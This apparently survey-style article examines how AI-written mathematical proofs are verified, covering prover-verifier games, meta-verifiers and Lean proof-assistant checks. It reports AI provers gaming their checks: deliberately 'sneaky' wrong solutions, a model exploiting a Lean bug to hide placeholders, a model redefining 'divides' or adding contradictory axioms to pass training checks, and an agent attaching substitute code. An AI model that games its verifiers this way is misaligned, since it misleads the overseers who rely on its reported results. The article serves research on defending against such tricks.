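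Barkallah and colleagues test a similar idea on a somewhat larger scale. A model rewrites the proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof, and then checks each module, assuming that any other modules it depends on are correct. On 16 First Proof solutions in which referees had found 24 errors, one run of this method found 66 per cent of the errors, compared with 54 per cent when the model read the original proof. About three-quarters of the reported errors were real under either method, so the modular method did not find more errors by being less selective. The verifier also checked that the main theorem matched the assigned problem, which guards against proofs that change the problem without saying so.

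Barkallah and colleagues then tested the method on 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. Even after eight runs with a smaller model, the method missed roughly 40 per cent of these errors. Some misses could come from the rewriting, which may change the original argument. They suggest training provers to write in modules from the start, so that the verifier would not have to rewrite the argument.

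### Sound proofs that rely on unstated conventions

The three sound proofs that Sun's verifier rejected all left out something that specialists take for granted. One was about a subgroup of a semi-simple Lie group, a type of group that describes continuous symmetries. Researchers in this area usually assume that such groups are linear, meaning their elements can be written as matrices. The general definition doesn't require this, so the verifier didn't add the assumption.

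The other two proofs answered a question about a positive semi-definite matrix. The definition allows zeros on the diagonal, but the proofs inverted the diagonal entries, which is impossible if any is zero. Experts accepted this step because the matrices that come up in practice have positive diagonals. The verifier applied the definitions correctly but didn't account for how people in the field use them.

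When Sun supplied the linearity assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the verifier accepted the first of these proofs. It initially marked a step as flawed because a formula it had found online looked different, but corrected this in the confirmation phase, since a different version of a formula doesn't make the original wrong. The sketch may also have helped, so the rerun doesn't show that the missing assumption was the only obstacle.

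Rejecting three of eleven sound proofs is a serious drawback, but the true conclusions aren't necessarily lost. An author who knows the rule can write "we assume that the group is linear", just as someone solving 3x = 12 can add that 3 is not zero. The provers in this test hadn't written their proofs for such a strict reader, and the rejection rate would probably be lower if they had.

Stating the convention also lets a reader decide whether it is part of the question. If it isn't, the prover has solved an easier problem. A verifier that filled in conventions would accept more sound proofs, but it would have to distinguish real conventions from false claims that the prover calls standard. This is hardest in unfamiliar fields, which is where 7A misled the simpler methods.

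### Rejecting only the gaps that matter

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, are more worried about losing sound proofs, because few attempts at very hard problems succeed and experts will read whatever the verifier passes. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of sound proofs that the verifier may reject, then try to reject as many flawed ones as possible within that limit.

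One model searches for errors in the whole proof and in smaller and smaller parts of it. Its instructions are to report a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on that step and a competent reader couldn't fill the gap with standard methods. A second model sees the full proof and classifies each reported error as unreal, minor or substantial. It votes 16 times on each error, and the system rejects the proof if any single error gets enough votes for "substantial".

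Whether a gap is substantial or minor depends on the type of proof. In an olympiad solution, a missing nontrivial argument is a substantial gap. In a research proof, it is minor if the prover states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, unless the verifier finds a specific reason the route fails. Sun's verifier would leave such a step open and eventually reject the proof, so the two systems can reach opposite verdicts on the same gap.

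The table shows the share of flawed proofs rejected when the verifier may reject at most 5 per cent of sound ones. Nie and colleagues used an older model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a verifier faced with problems it can't solve.

| Proofs | Repeated votes on the whole proof | One-sided verification | With extra training for judging errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
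| Hard2Verify (olympiad and Putnam) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

These are large improvements, but about four in ten flawed research proofs still pass. The researchers also chose the number of votes needed for rejection using the same proofs they tested. When they chose it using separate Putnam solutions, the untrained version rejected 2 of 50 sound proofs and 45 of 58 flawed ones. These figures are a better guide to how it would work in practice.

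Suppose again that one candidate proof in 200 is sound. At the First Proof rates, experts would have to read about 135 proofs for each sound one after repeated voting, and about 89 after one-sided verification. This saves a lot of work, but it makes sense only if experts read the proofs that pass.

A deceptive prover can also exploit the lenient standard by leaving out the derivation exactly where the argument fails and describing a plausible route instead. This works if the verifier finds no specific obstacle. Nie and colleagues didn't test a prover that did this.

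With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions held after corrections. The method also found an error in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the error.

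### Translating each step into logic

In all these systems, a language model still decides whether a step follows. Some newer systems instead use a solver, a program that checks whether one logical formula follows from others. The prover writes in ordinary language, and a language model translates each step into a formula.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent. The question is whether he qualified for a benefit in 2023 and, according to a document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. One step in the argument is that Charlie was at most 18 in 2023. This follows from his birth year only with the added premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. VeriCoT looks for missing premises like this in the question, the document and common sense, translates them too, and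 lists them for the user.

VeriCoT reports a step as a contradiction if it conflicts with what is already established, as ungrounded if it can't find acceptable premises to support the step, and as untranslatable if it can't express the step in its logic. Feng and colleagues say it would report a contradiction if the argument included the step that Charlie was at most 15. But someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15, so by the logic they give, the step is only unsupported.

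They tested VeriCoT on arguments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Questions | Correct answers overall | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedicine | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

In biomedicine, answers whose arguments passed VeriCoT's check were only slightly more likely to be right, so a pass is weak evidence that an answer is correct. In tax law, VeriCoT passed the arguments for only about one in six correct answers. It may have been right to reject some of the others, since a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Arguments failed most often because they contained ungrounded steps.

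The solver cannot check whether a premise is true, so VeriCoT evaluates the premises it adds with another language model. In the tax-law test, that model rated about 84 per cent of the common-sense premises acceptable. If a false premise is accepted, the solver can derive false conclusions from it through valid steps.

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, tested human-written arguments for logic problems with a solver that could use only the premises each step named. Only 202 of the 386 arguments passed every check. In one problem, one premise was that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and another was that he sat in two parliaments. The writer concluded that some German politician had sat in both, but cited only the premise about the parliaments. The conclusion is true, but it also depends on the uncited premise that Schmidt was a German politician.

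Of the 230 steps that didn't follow from their named premises, 191 did follow once the solver could use all the premises in the problem. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and found 21 reasoning errors, 11 translation errors and 7 errors in the dataset. So fewer than one in ten failed steps contained bad reasoning. Rechecking a failed step with all the premises takes little extra work and separates missing citations, which the writer can then correct, from more serious problems.

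A flawed step can also pass if it is mistranslated. Ansari and Liza compared 50 steps that had passed with their translations and judged 46 of the translations faithful. Three formulas contained more than the original sentence, and one changed its meaning in a way that could let a bad step through. *VeriLogic* (2026), which translates premises and questions into the language of the proof assistant Lean, likewise warns that a checked proof doesn't show that the translation was right.

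*LeanSide* (2026) also uses Lean to check proofs that people write in ordinary language. In its user studies, very few incorrect or incomplete proofs passed. However, of 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. It therefore rejected 27 per cent of the correct proofs, about the same share as Sun's verifier, although the proofs were very different.

The size of a step also matters, because a powerful solver can skip several claims in one step and leave the argument the reader sees unchecked. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses Lean to produce training data for step-checking models, therefore requires a one-sentence explanation of each formal step and forbids using certain automatic tools to finish a proof in one go. *ProofGap* (2026) has a model write in a small command language, where each command performs one recognisable piece of reasoning and a program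 checks its exact effect. The model can give an automatic solver every available premise or only a chosen few. Choosing them records what the step depends on and makes the solver less likely to succeed by using a premise unrelated to the written argument.

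## Can a model be trained to write arguments that a weaker verifier can check?

People wrote all of these step rules, but rules can also emerge from training two models. A strong prover writes solutions, a weaker verifier scores them, and training rewards the prover for correct solutions that score highly. Nobody tells the prover to number its claims or cite its premises, but it may learn to do so if that raises its reward.

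### How the game works

Researchers call this set-up a prover-verifier game. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested it at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Before each attempt, they told the prover to be either helpful or "sneaky". The helpful prover's goal is to get the verifier to accept a correct solution, and the sneaky prover's is to get it to accept a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones using examples from both roles.

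In the theoretical version, the verifier gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1 and tries to minimise its average error over an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions. The prover's reward must be higher for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with v.

In one problem, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. In the fourth round of training, the sneaky prover wrote a neat, detailed solution that gave 1150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each.

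The scores in the table are invented, but the rewards follow the formula that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues. The formula subtracts the batch's average score, here 1, from each score. If a solution scores above average, its reward is the difference when the solution fits the role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1.

| Solution | Answer | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
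|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $75 (correct) | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B | $100 (wrong) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | $75 (correct) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | $60 (wrong) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the next round, the researchers train a new verifier on pairs of correct and wrong solutions to other problems, including some written by the latest prover. If the verifier scores a correct solution 0 and a wrong one 2, as with C and B, those scores imply only a 12 per cent chance that the correct one is better. Training therefore raises the correct solution's score and lowers the wrong one's. The researchers then reset the prover to its original state and train it against the new verifier.

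Solution C shows why this training might reduce accuracy. The solution is correct, but the helpful prover loses as much for writing it as for writing B.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game with a single prover that always argues for "yes". They proved that the result depends on the order in which the two sides choose their strategies. If the prover chooses first, the verifier can learn from any difference between the prover's messages for true and false claims, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. If both choose at once, the verifier may ignore the prover, and then neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

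The game works as intended when the verifier goes first and commits to a standard of evidence before it sees the question. The prover can then get a "yes" only by supplying evidence that meets the standard, and a good verifier picks a standard that can be met only for true claims.

In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 image was blue or red, but could see only part of it. The prover learned to send the location of a blue plus. If there was none, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject that patch.

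Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier, trained the prover further against it, and used an optimiser to search directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier still rejected all or nearly all false claims, with scores of 1.0 and 0.99, whereas a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover rejected none. The researchers warn that the verifier may still accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

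### What training did to verifiers and to human readers

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

Solutions from the helpful prover became easier for people to judge as the game went on. In the main study, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements. By the end of the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which was much worse at mathematics. Nobody had trained the prover on human reactions, so writing for a small verifier seems to have helped people too. But the wrong solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the study doesn't show whether people became harder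 to deceive.

The evidence on deliberately wrong solutions is weaker and less encouraging. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious errors, such as 45 + 90 = 110. Later ones tended to have a single flaw, like the paint calculation, in otherwise sound reasoning, and people caught them less often. This finding comes from a pilot with only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

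The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them, using three rewards. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Against verifiers built with a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until the fifth round.

Training can also fail for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, the verifier can learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. This happened early in Kirchner and colleagues' training, when a tiny classifier could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly. By the last round, the classifier did no better than chance. *V₁* (2026) describes another failure, in which a model that writes programs starts to submit empty ones because its verifier earns an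 easy reward for marking them wrong.

### The cost in accuracy and a way to avoid it

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

As a remedy, they also suggested having one model solve the problem by any method and another rewrite the solution for a reader. This could have the further benefit of not teaching the first model to hide its intentions, which might happen if it were trained to make its own working look good.

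Kim and Lee tried to train such a model in their decoupled game. They first trained a solver for accuracy and froze it. A second model, the faithful translator, then learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier could check it, while a sneaky translator wrote arguments for wrong answers. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer even when that answer was wrong, but it lost reward if it made a wrong answer unusually convincing.

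| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The rewriting barely reduced accuracy, but the comparison with the ordinary game may be unfair. The prover in the ordinary game had to write its final argument without any rough work beforehand, and Kim and Lee say this could have caused much of its loss of accuracy. They also used small, old models and ran no human study. The accuracy figures don't show whether a reader could tell which answers were correct.

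One of their examples raises doubts about that. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then answers 168 without writing down the addition. The sneaky translator gets the same two numbers but answers 126. An earlier version of the faithful translator was wordier but included the line 42 + 126 = 168. Training shortened the solution by removing the one step that separates the correct answer from the wrong one. A written rule could have forbidden leaving that step out.

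The game also counts a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. The argument the reader sees may therefore have little to do with how the solver found the answer. This doesn't matter if the argument is sound, but a convincing translation is no evidence that the solver reasoned well.

Newer models still show some tension between accuracy and clarity. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across twelve open models, the more accurate ones tended to write less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came eleventh for usefulness. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though, because Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and came first for usefulness.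 The study tested the models' raw working notes, which a translator could rewrite.

### More rounds and more provers

A verifier that receives only one message can't ask about a suspicious step. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares what the verifier could settle in theory if it could ask questions or consult a second prover.

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class of problems |
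|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | one | one message | NP |
| Debate | two, opposed | many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | one | many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | two, unable to talk to each other | many rounds | NEXP |

NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A verifier that can ask one prover many questions has as much theoretical power as one that judges a debate. Two provers who can't coordinate their replies give the verifier more power because it can check their answers against each other, as it does when it questions separate copies in cross-examination.

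Hammond and Adam-Day also changed the training objective to score the verifier on its worst case instead of its average, because a prover can reuse any false argument that fools the verifier. They prove that the equilibria of this game correspond to valid proof systems, and that the correspondence Anil and colleagues found in their own game fails under more general conditions.

Protocols with greater theoretical power didn't always work better in practice. In one test, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points were identical apart from how they were drawn. It could pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier learned to do this well with one prover and many rounds. It couldn't with only one message, and learning was harder with two provers.

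In a second test, GPT-4o helped the smaller GPT-4o-mini decide whether programs did what their descriptions required. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Both forms of neural interactive proof improved accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone, and the two-prover form left the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged every time. But after a change to the training method, the verifier trained alone improved a lot and debate did particularly well in the worst cases, so the comparison depends partly on how the models learn. Hammond and Adam-Day caution against treating these methods as a guarantee of safety.

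### Checking the verifier's reasons

A verifier can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because of an error in line 12. The verifier could wrongly fault line 3 instead, give the proof 0 and still receive the full reward.

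Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults the verifier reported were real and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero. The meta-verifier's average rating of the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. The higher rating partly reflects how well the verifier had learned to get high ratings from the meta-verifier.

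They also rewarded the prover for judging its own work accurately. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus up to 0.24 for an accurate self-assessment. If the analysis in that self-assessment is otherwise good, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
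| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the verifier finds a flaw, the prover earns more reward by admitting it. But the prover loses reward by being honest when the verifier misses a fatal flaw, which is when the reader most needs a warning. If the verifier gives such a proof a score of 1, the prover earns 1.00 by calling the proof perfect and only 0.76 by giving itself the 0 it deserves.

Expert graders found that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem it fully solved, it produced a proof that passed all 64 of its own checks. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

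*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for university-level proofs. Its second model compares the verifier's reasons with an expert's notes on the same proof, which is easier than judging the reasons from scratch. The table shows results on 94 proofs excluded from training, with each row adding to the one above except where stated.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
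|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons (instead of verdicts only) | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| More valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding good reasons helped, but with so few proofs the gain could be due to chance. The extra expert-marked proofs were mostly invalid and made the verifier reject too many proofs. Adding more valid proofs corrected this. The final system did better on both measures than GPT-5.5, which accepted 63.2 per cent of valid proofs and rejected 80 per cent of invalid ones.

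Kong and colleagues also show that a correct verdict can rest on wrong or incomplete reasons. On a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid ones, but it rejected only 55.1 per cent for reasons that adequately matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore lacked adequate reasons.

### Will the learned rules hold against a stronger prover?

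Learned rules lack the soundness guarantee of a classical interactive proof, which holds against any prover. They also lack the weaker guarantee that *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes for interactive arguments, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful prover, and they tested only a limited set of attacks from those provers.

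Some evidence suggests that what a verifier learns carries over to new attackers. Anil and colleagues' verifier withstood a prover with more training than the one it had learned from, and Kirchner and colleagues' larger verifiers withstood rewards that they hadn't met in training. But Anil and colleagues used toy problems, and Kirchner and colleagues' attacks stopped after 8,000 steps. A more capable prover could search for longer or find kinds of argument that the original prover never tried.

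The results also depend on the gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. They hadn't tuned the training for every size, so better settings might help.

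Other experiments show that if a verifier has a weakness, further training can teach the prover to exploit it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward from an imperfect verifier rose while its answers became less correct. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its output, which led the model judging it to accept failed work until the researchers added another check.

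Kong and colleagues' eight checks suggest that such weaknesses are often consistent. A single check accepted 23 per cent of invalid proofs, and 15 per cent passed all eight. If the checks made independent mistakes, only about one invalid proof in 128,000 would pass all eight. The verifier must therefore make many of the same mistakes each time, and a prover could learn to exploit them.

Developers can retrain the verifier as the prover improves, but they need to know which of the new proofs are flawed. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of proofs in their last two rounds of training. Their system checked each new proof many times and labelled it correct if no check found a genuine fault. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. Still, if every check misses the same flaw, the system labels the proof correct and trains the next verifier to accept it.

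Evidence from outside the game can break this cycle. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a correction based on audits reversed the fall in correctness. Training data checked by Lean, as in *LeanPRM*, could also help, because a persuasive explanation doesn't affect Lean's checks.

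## What does a proof assistant rule out, and how have false proofs still passed?

Persuasive writing has no effect on a proof assistant such as Lean, because the program that decides whether a proof passes doesn't read prose. The prover writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's language. Lean converts this source text into a proof term that spells out every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference against a fixed list of rules.

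### A two-line proof

Here is the step from 3x = 12 to x = 4 in Lean, for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on):

```lean
theorem cancel_three (x : Nat) (h : 3 * x = 3 * 4) : x = 4 :=
  Nat.eq_of_mul_eq_mul_left (by decide) h
```

The first line states the theorem that, for a natural number x, if 3x = 3 × 4, then x = 4. It names the premise h. The second line proves the theorem using a library theorem about cancelling, which needs a proof that the factor is greater than zero and a proof that the two products are equal. The words "by decide" produce the first proof by running a tactic, a program that writes part of a proof. The premise h serves as the second.

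Lean handles these lines in three stages:

1. It works out what every name refers to and fills in details that the text leaves out, such as that the factor is 3.
2. It runs the tactic and puts the result in place, which completes the proof term.
3. The kernel checks that the first input proves 0 < 3, that the second proves 3x = 3 × 4, and that the library theorem then gives exactly x = 4.

The kernel treats a statement as a type of object and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is therefore much like checking that a date isn't passed to a function that takes a number.

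Lean rejects the false proof that 2 = 1 because the prover would have to supply a proof that a − b is greater than zero. The prover can write "clearly" or "by a standard result" in a comment, but Lean discards comments before the kernel runs. The prover can't use a word in two senses, because each name in the term has a single definition. If the prover skips a step, the library theorem lacks one of its inputs and the check fails. Tactics hide some steps from human readers, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so a bug in a tactic leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

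Making a proof longer doesn't help a flaw get past a proof assistant. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Anthropic's formalisation of that theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. Spot checks of a text that long would almost certainly miss a single bad step, but the kernel checks every step. However, a sound proof doesn't pass until somebody has filled in every detail, including those that specialists would accept without comment.

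The kernel checks only that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use, not that it means what the reader thinks it means. Even when it does, a prover still has some room to get a false proof accepted, mostly through the software and files around the kernel.

### Placeholders, axioms and compiled code

Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious group. For honest attempts, it is usually enough to look for the blue double tick that the editor shows when the kernel has accepted a theorem. But the tick doesn't cover the earlier results and axioms that the proof relies on, so a dishonest prover can put the flaw there.

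The simplest way to get a false proof past a proof assistant is to use a placeholder. In Lean, a prover can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will still check the rest. If the placeholder is in an earlier lemma, Lean still marks the main theorem as checked. But Lean records each placeholder as a dependence on an axiom named sorryAx, and a single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on.

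Searching the text for the word "sorry" is a weaker check. In Lean 4.9.0, a proof-suggesting tactic could, under certain conditions, leave a gap in a proof without recording the usual placeholder warning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, learned to exploit this. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. The table shows how many of the model's proofs of Putnam competition problems passed the text search but depended on the axiom sorryAx.

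| Attempts per problem | Independent attempts | Attempts guided by a tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang don't attribute these counts to the search procedure, but the extra attempts produced more false successes. Someone comparing the two methods without the axiom list would have credited both with problems they hadn't solved.

A prover can also add its own axiom. Lean has a proposition called False, which, according to Lean's reference manual, can be proved only from inconsistent assumptions. A prover that adds False as an axiom can prove any theorem, because everything follows from a contradiction. The axiom list exposes this too. For an ordinary proof, it contains at most three standard axioms: that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any collection known to be nonempty, and a rule for treating related objects as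 equal. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

The third gap comes from calculation. The kernel calculates slowly, so Lean also lets a proof compile a calculation into machine code, run it and accept the answer as an axiom. The reader then has to trust the compiler and any library function whose compiled version differs from its logical definition. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found a function whose two versions gave different results. For a one-byte piece of a text at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. This "proves" that an empty text equals a nonempty one, and the firm used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

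The editor showed the blue ticks, but the axiom list contained a fourth entry for the compiled calculation. The kernel had never checked that calculation, so this was not a kernel bug. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6, and Lean's developers had fully fixed it within five days of the report.

A ban on compiled calculations also excludes sound arguments. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that write software along with Lean proofs that it meets its specifications. The grader normally accepts only the three standard axioms, and it rejected 368 results under this rule, mostly because of compiled calculations. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to prove that converting each number from 0 to 57 into a character and back returns the same number, and it used a compiled program to test all 58 cases. The claim is true, but the kernel hadn't checked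 it, and 28 of the 53 specifications in that run failed for the same reason. The agent might have been able to prove many of them in a form that the kernel can check, so the rule may have added work more than it blocked true conclusions.

### Code that changes what the text means

Lean lets users add notation, write tactics and change how it parses the word "theorem". This helps mathematicians because each field has its own notation. But a prover can use the same features to give the kernel a different statement from the one the reader sees.

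In early 2026, Meituan's LongCat team found false proofs passing its checks while training a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. The training rewarded a proof if it compiled and left the target theorem unchanged, but the model could edit everything else in the file. Around the 80th training step, its success rate jumped. The team investigated, and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) sorts the model's tricks into nine patterns, illustrated with a Putnam problem about a nonempty set S of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, and the question is whether S must contain every positive integer.

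| Pattern | What happens | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the theorem | A trivial statement takes over the theorem's name | Compare the statement with the original |
| Stop early | A command makes Lean ignore the rest of the file | Confirm that the compiled result contains the theorem |
| Add an assumption | A contradictory axiom proves everything | List the axioms |
| Change the syntax | New commands or notation bypass normal processing or hide errors | Export the proof and check it separately |
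| Switch off safety checks | The theorem helps to prove itself | Forbid unsafe definitions |
| Add a global premise | The theorem gains a contradictory condition | Compare the full statement, including its premises |
| Redefine a basic concept | For example, every power equals 0 | Compare the definitions behind the statement |
| Substitute a local meaning | For example, every number divides every other | Compare the definitions behind the statement |
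| Alter a prerequisite | For example, a constant changes from 2025 to 15 | Compare the definitions behind the statement |

The Putnam problem becomes trivial if "divides" is defined so that every number divides every other. S contains some n, and every positive integer "divides" 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, so S contains every positive integer. The kernel is right to accept this proof, but the proof is about a relation that has nothing to do with division.

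The LongCat team wrote a program that analyses the structure of each submission and compares it with the original problem. The team then resumed training from step 80 with this check in place. The table compares the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Model trained on the old reward | Model trained on the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| The proof compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
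| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The proof also passes the structural check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The new check rejected about 71 per cent of the first model's proofs that the old checks had accepted. The second model cheated less and produced far more valid proofs, but the new check still rejected 29 per cent of its apparent successes. Some of the rejected proofs may have been legitimate, because the check looks for suspicious forms and the published counts don't separate legitimate proofs from cheats. The check also covers only tricks that the team had already found or imagined, because it is a list of forbidden moves.

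In Vero, agents may write only in marked places, and the grader copies the text in those places into a fresh version of the project. This discards any change an agent makes elsewhere, such as weakening a specification. The grader then runs the axiom check. A third layer looks for definitions within the permitted text that make a proof trivial, such as one under which "less than or equal to" holds between any two numbers. A language model judges some of the doubtful cases, so this layer can make the same kinds of mistake as other model graders.

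Ye and colleagues found the most deceptive trick while developing the benchmark. An agent had to write a program that finds the shortest route through a network and prove that its answers are right. It defined the function as the length of the shortest route, if there is one, without saying how to find it, then attached an ordinary algorithm for the computer to run instead. The proof was true by definition and established nothing about the algorithm. The algorithm agreed with the reference program on all 20,440 test networks, so testing wouldn't have exposed the trick. The grader now rejects any submission that attaches replacement code in this way.

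### What comparator checks

Lean's guide arranges its recommended checks in order of strictness:

| Check | What it adds | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | Earlier results, axioms and the authors' honesty |
| Axiom list | Exposes placeholders, added axioms and compiled calculations | That no code has bypassed the kernel or changed the statement's meaning |
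| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | That the stored files are well formed and no hostile code has taken over the computer |
| Comparator | Isolates the prover's code and compares the theorem with a trusted copy | The trusted copy, the isolation, comparator itself, the kernel and Lean's logic |

The guide recommends comparator for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. The user writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem's statement but no proof, and the prover submits a "solution" file. Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes what happens next:

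1. The tool builds the challenge in a sandbox, which limits what running code can change, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the solution. Any code the prover has written runs only inside the sandbox.
3. It checks that the theorem has the same statement in both exports, along with every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the user has permitted.
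5. Outside the sandbox, it runs the exported proof through the kernel again. The user can also have a second kernel, nanoda, check it.

A prover that changes the meaning of "divides" fails at step 3, because the solution's theorem now depends on a different definition. A prover that adds an axiom fails at step 4. Code that interferes with Lean's error messages or with its record of which proofs the kernel has checked has no effect, because the export leaves that code out.

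The result is reliable only if the user controls the build settings and everything the challenge file imports, and has not compiled the solution beforehand, since the solution's code could have altered the challenge. The tool also must not run with administrator rights, and the solution must not be able to escape the sandbox. Finally, the kernel must be correct, or at least one of the two kernels if the user has turned on nanoda as the second.

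Another gap arises when a challenge leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask the prover to fill a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to that answer. The prover can instead fill the blank with the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so the documentation requires a person or another program to check the answer as well.

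### Bugs in the kernel

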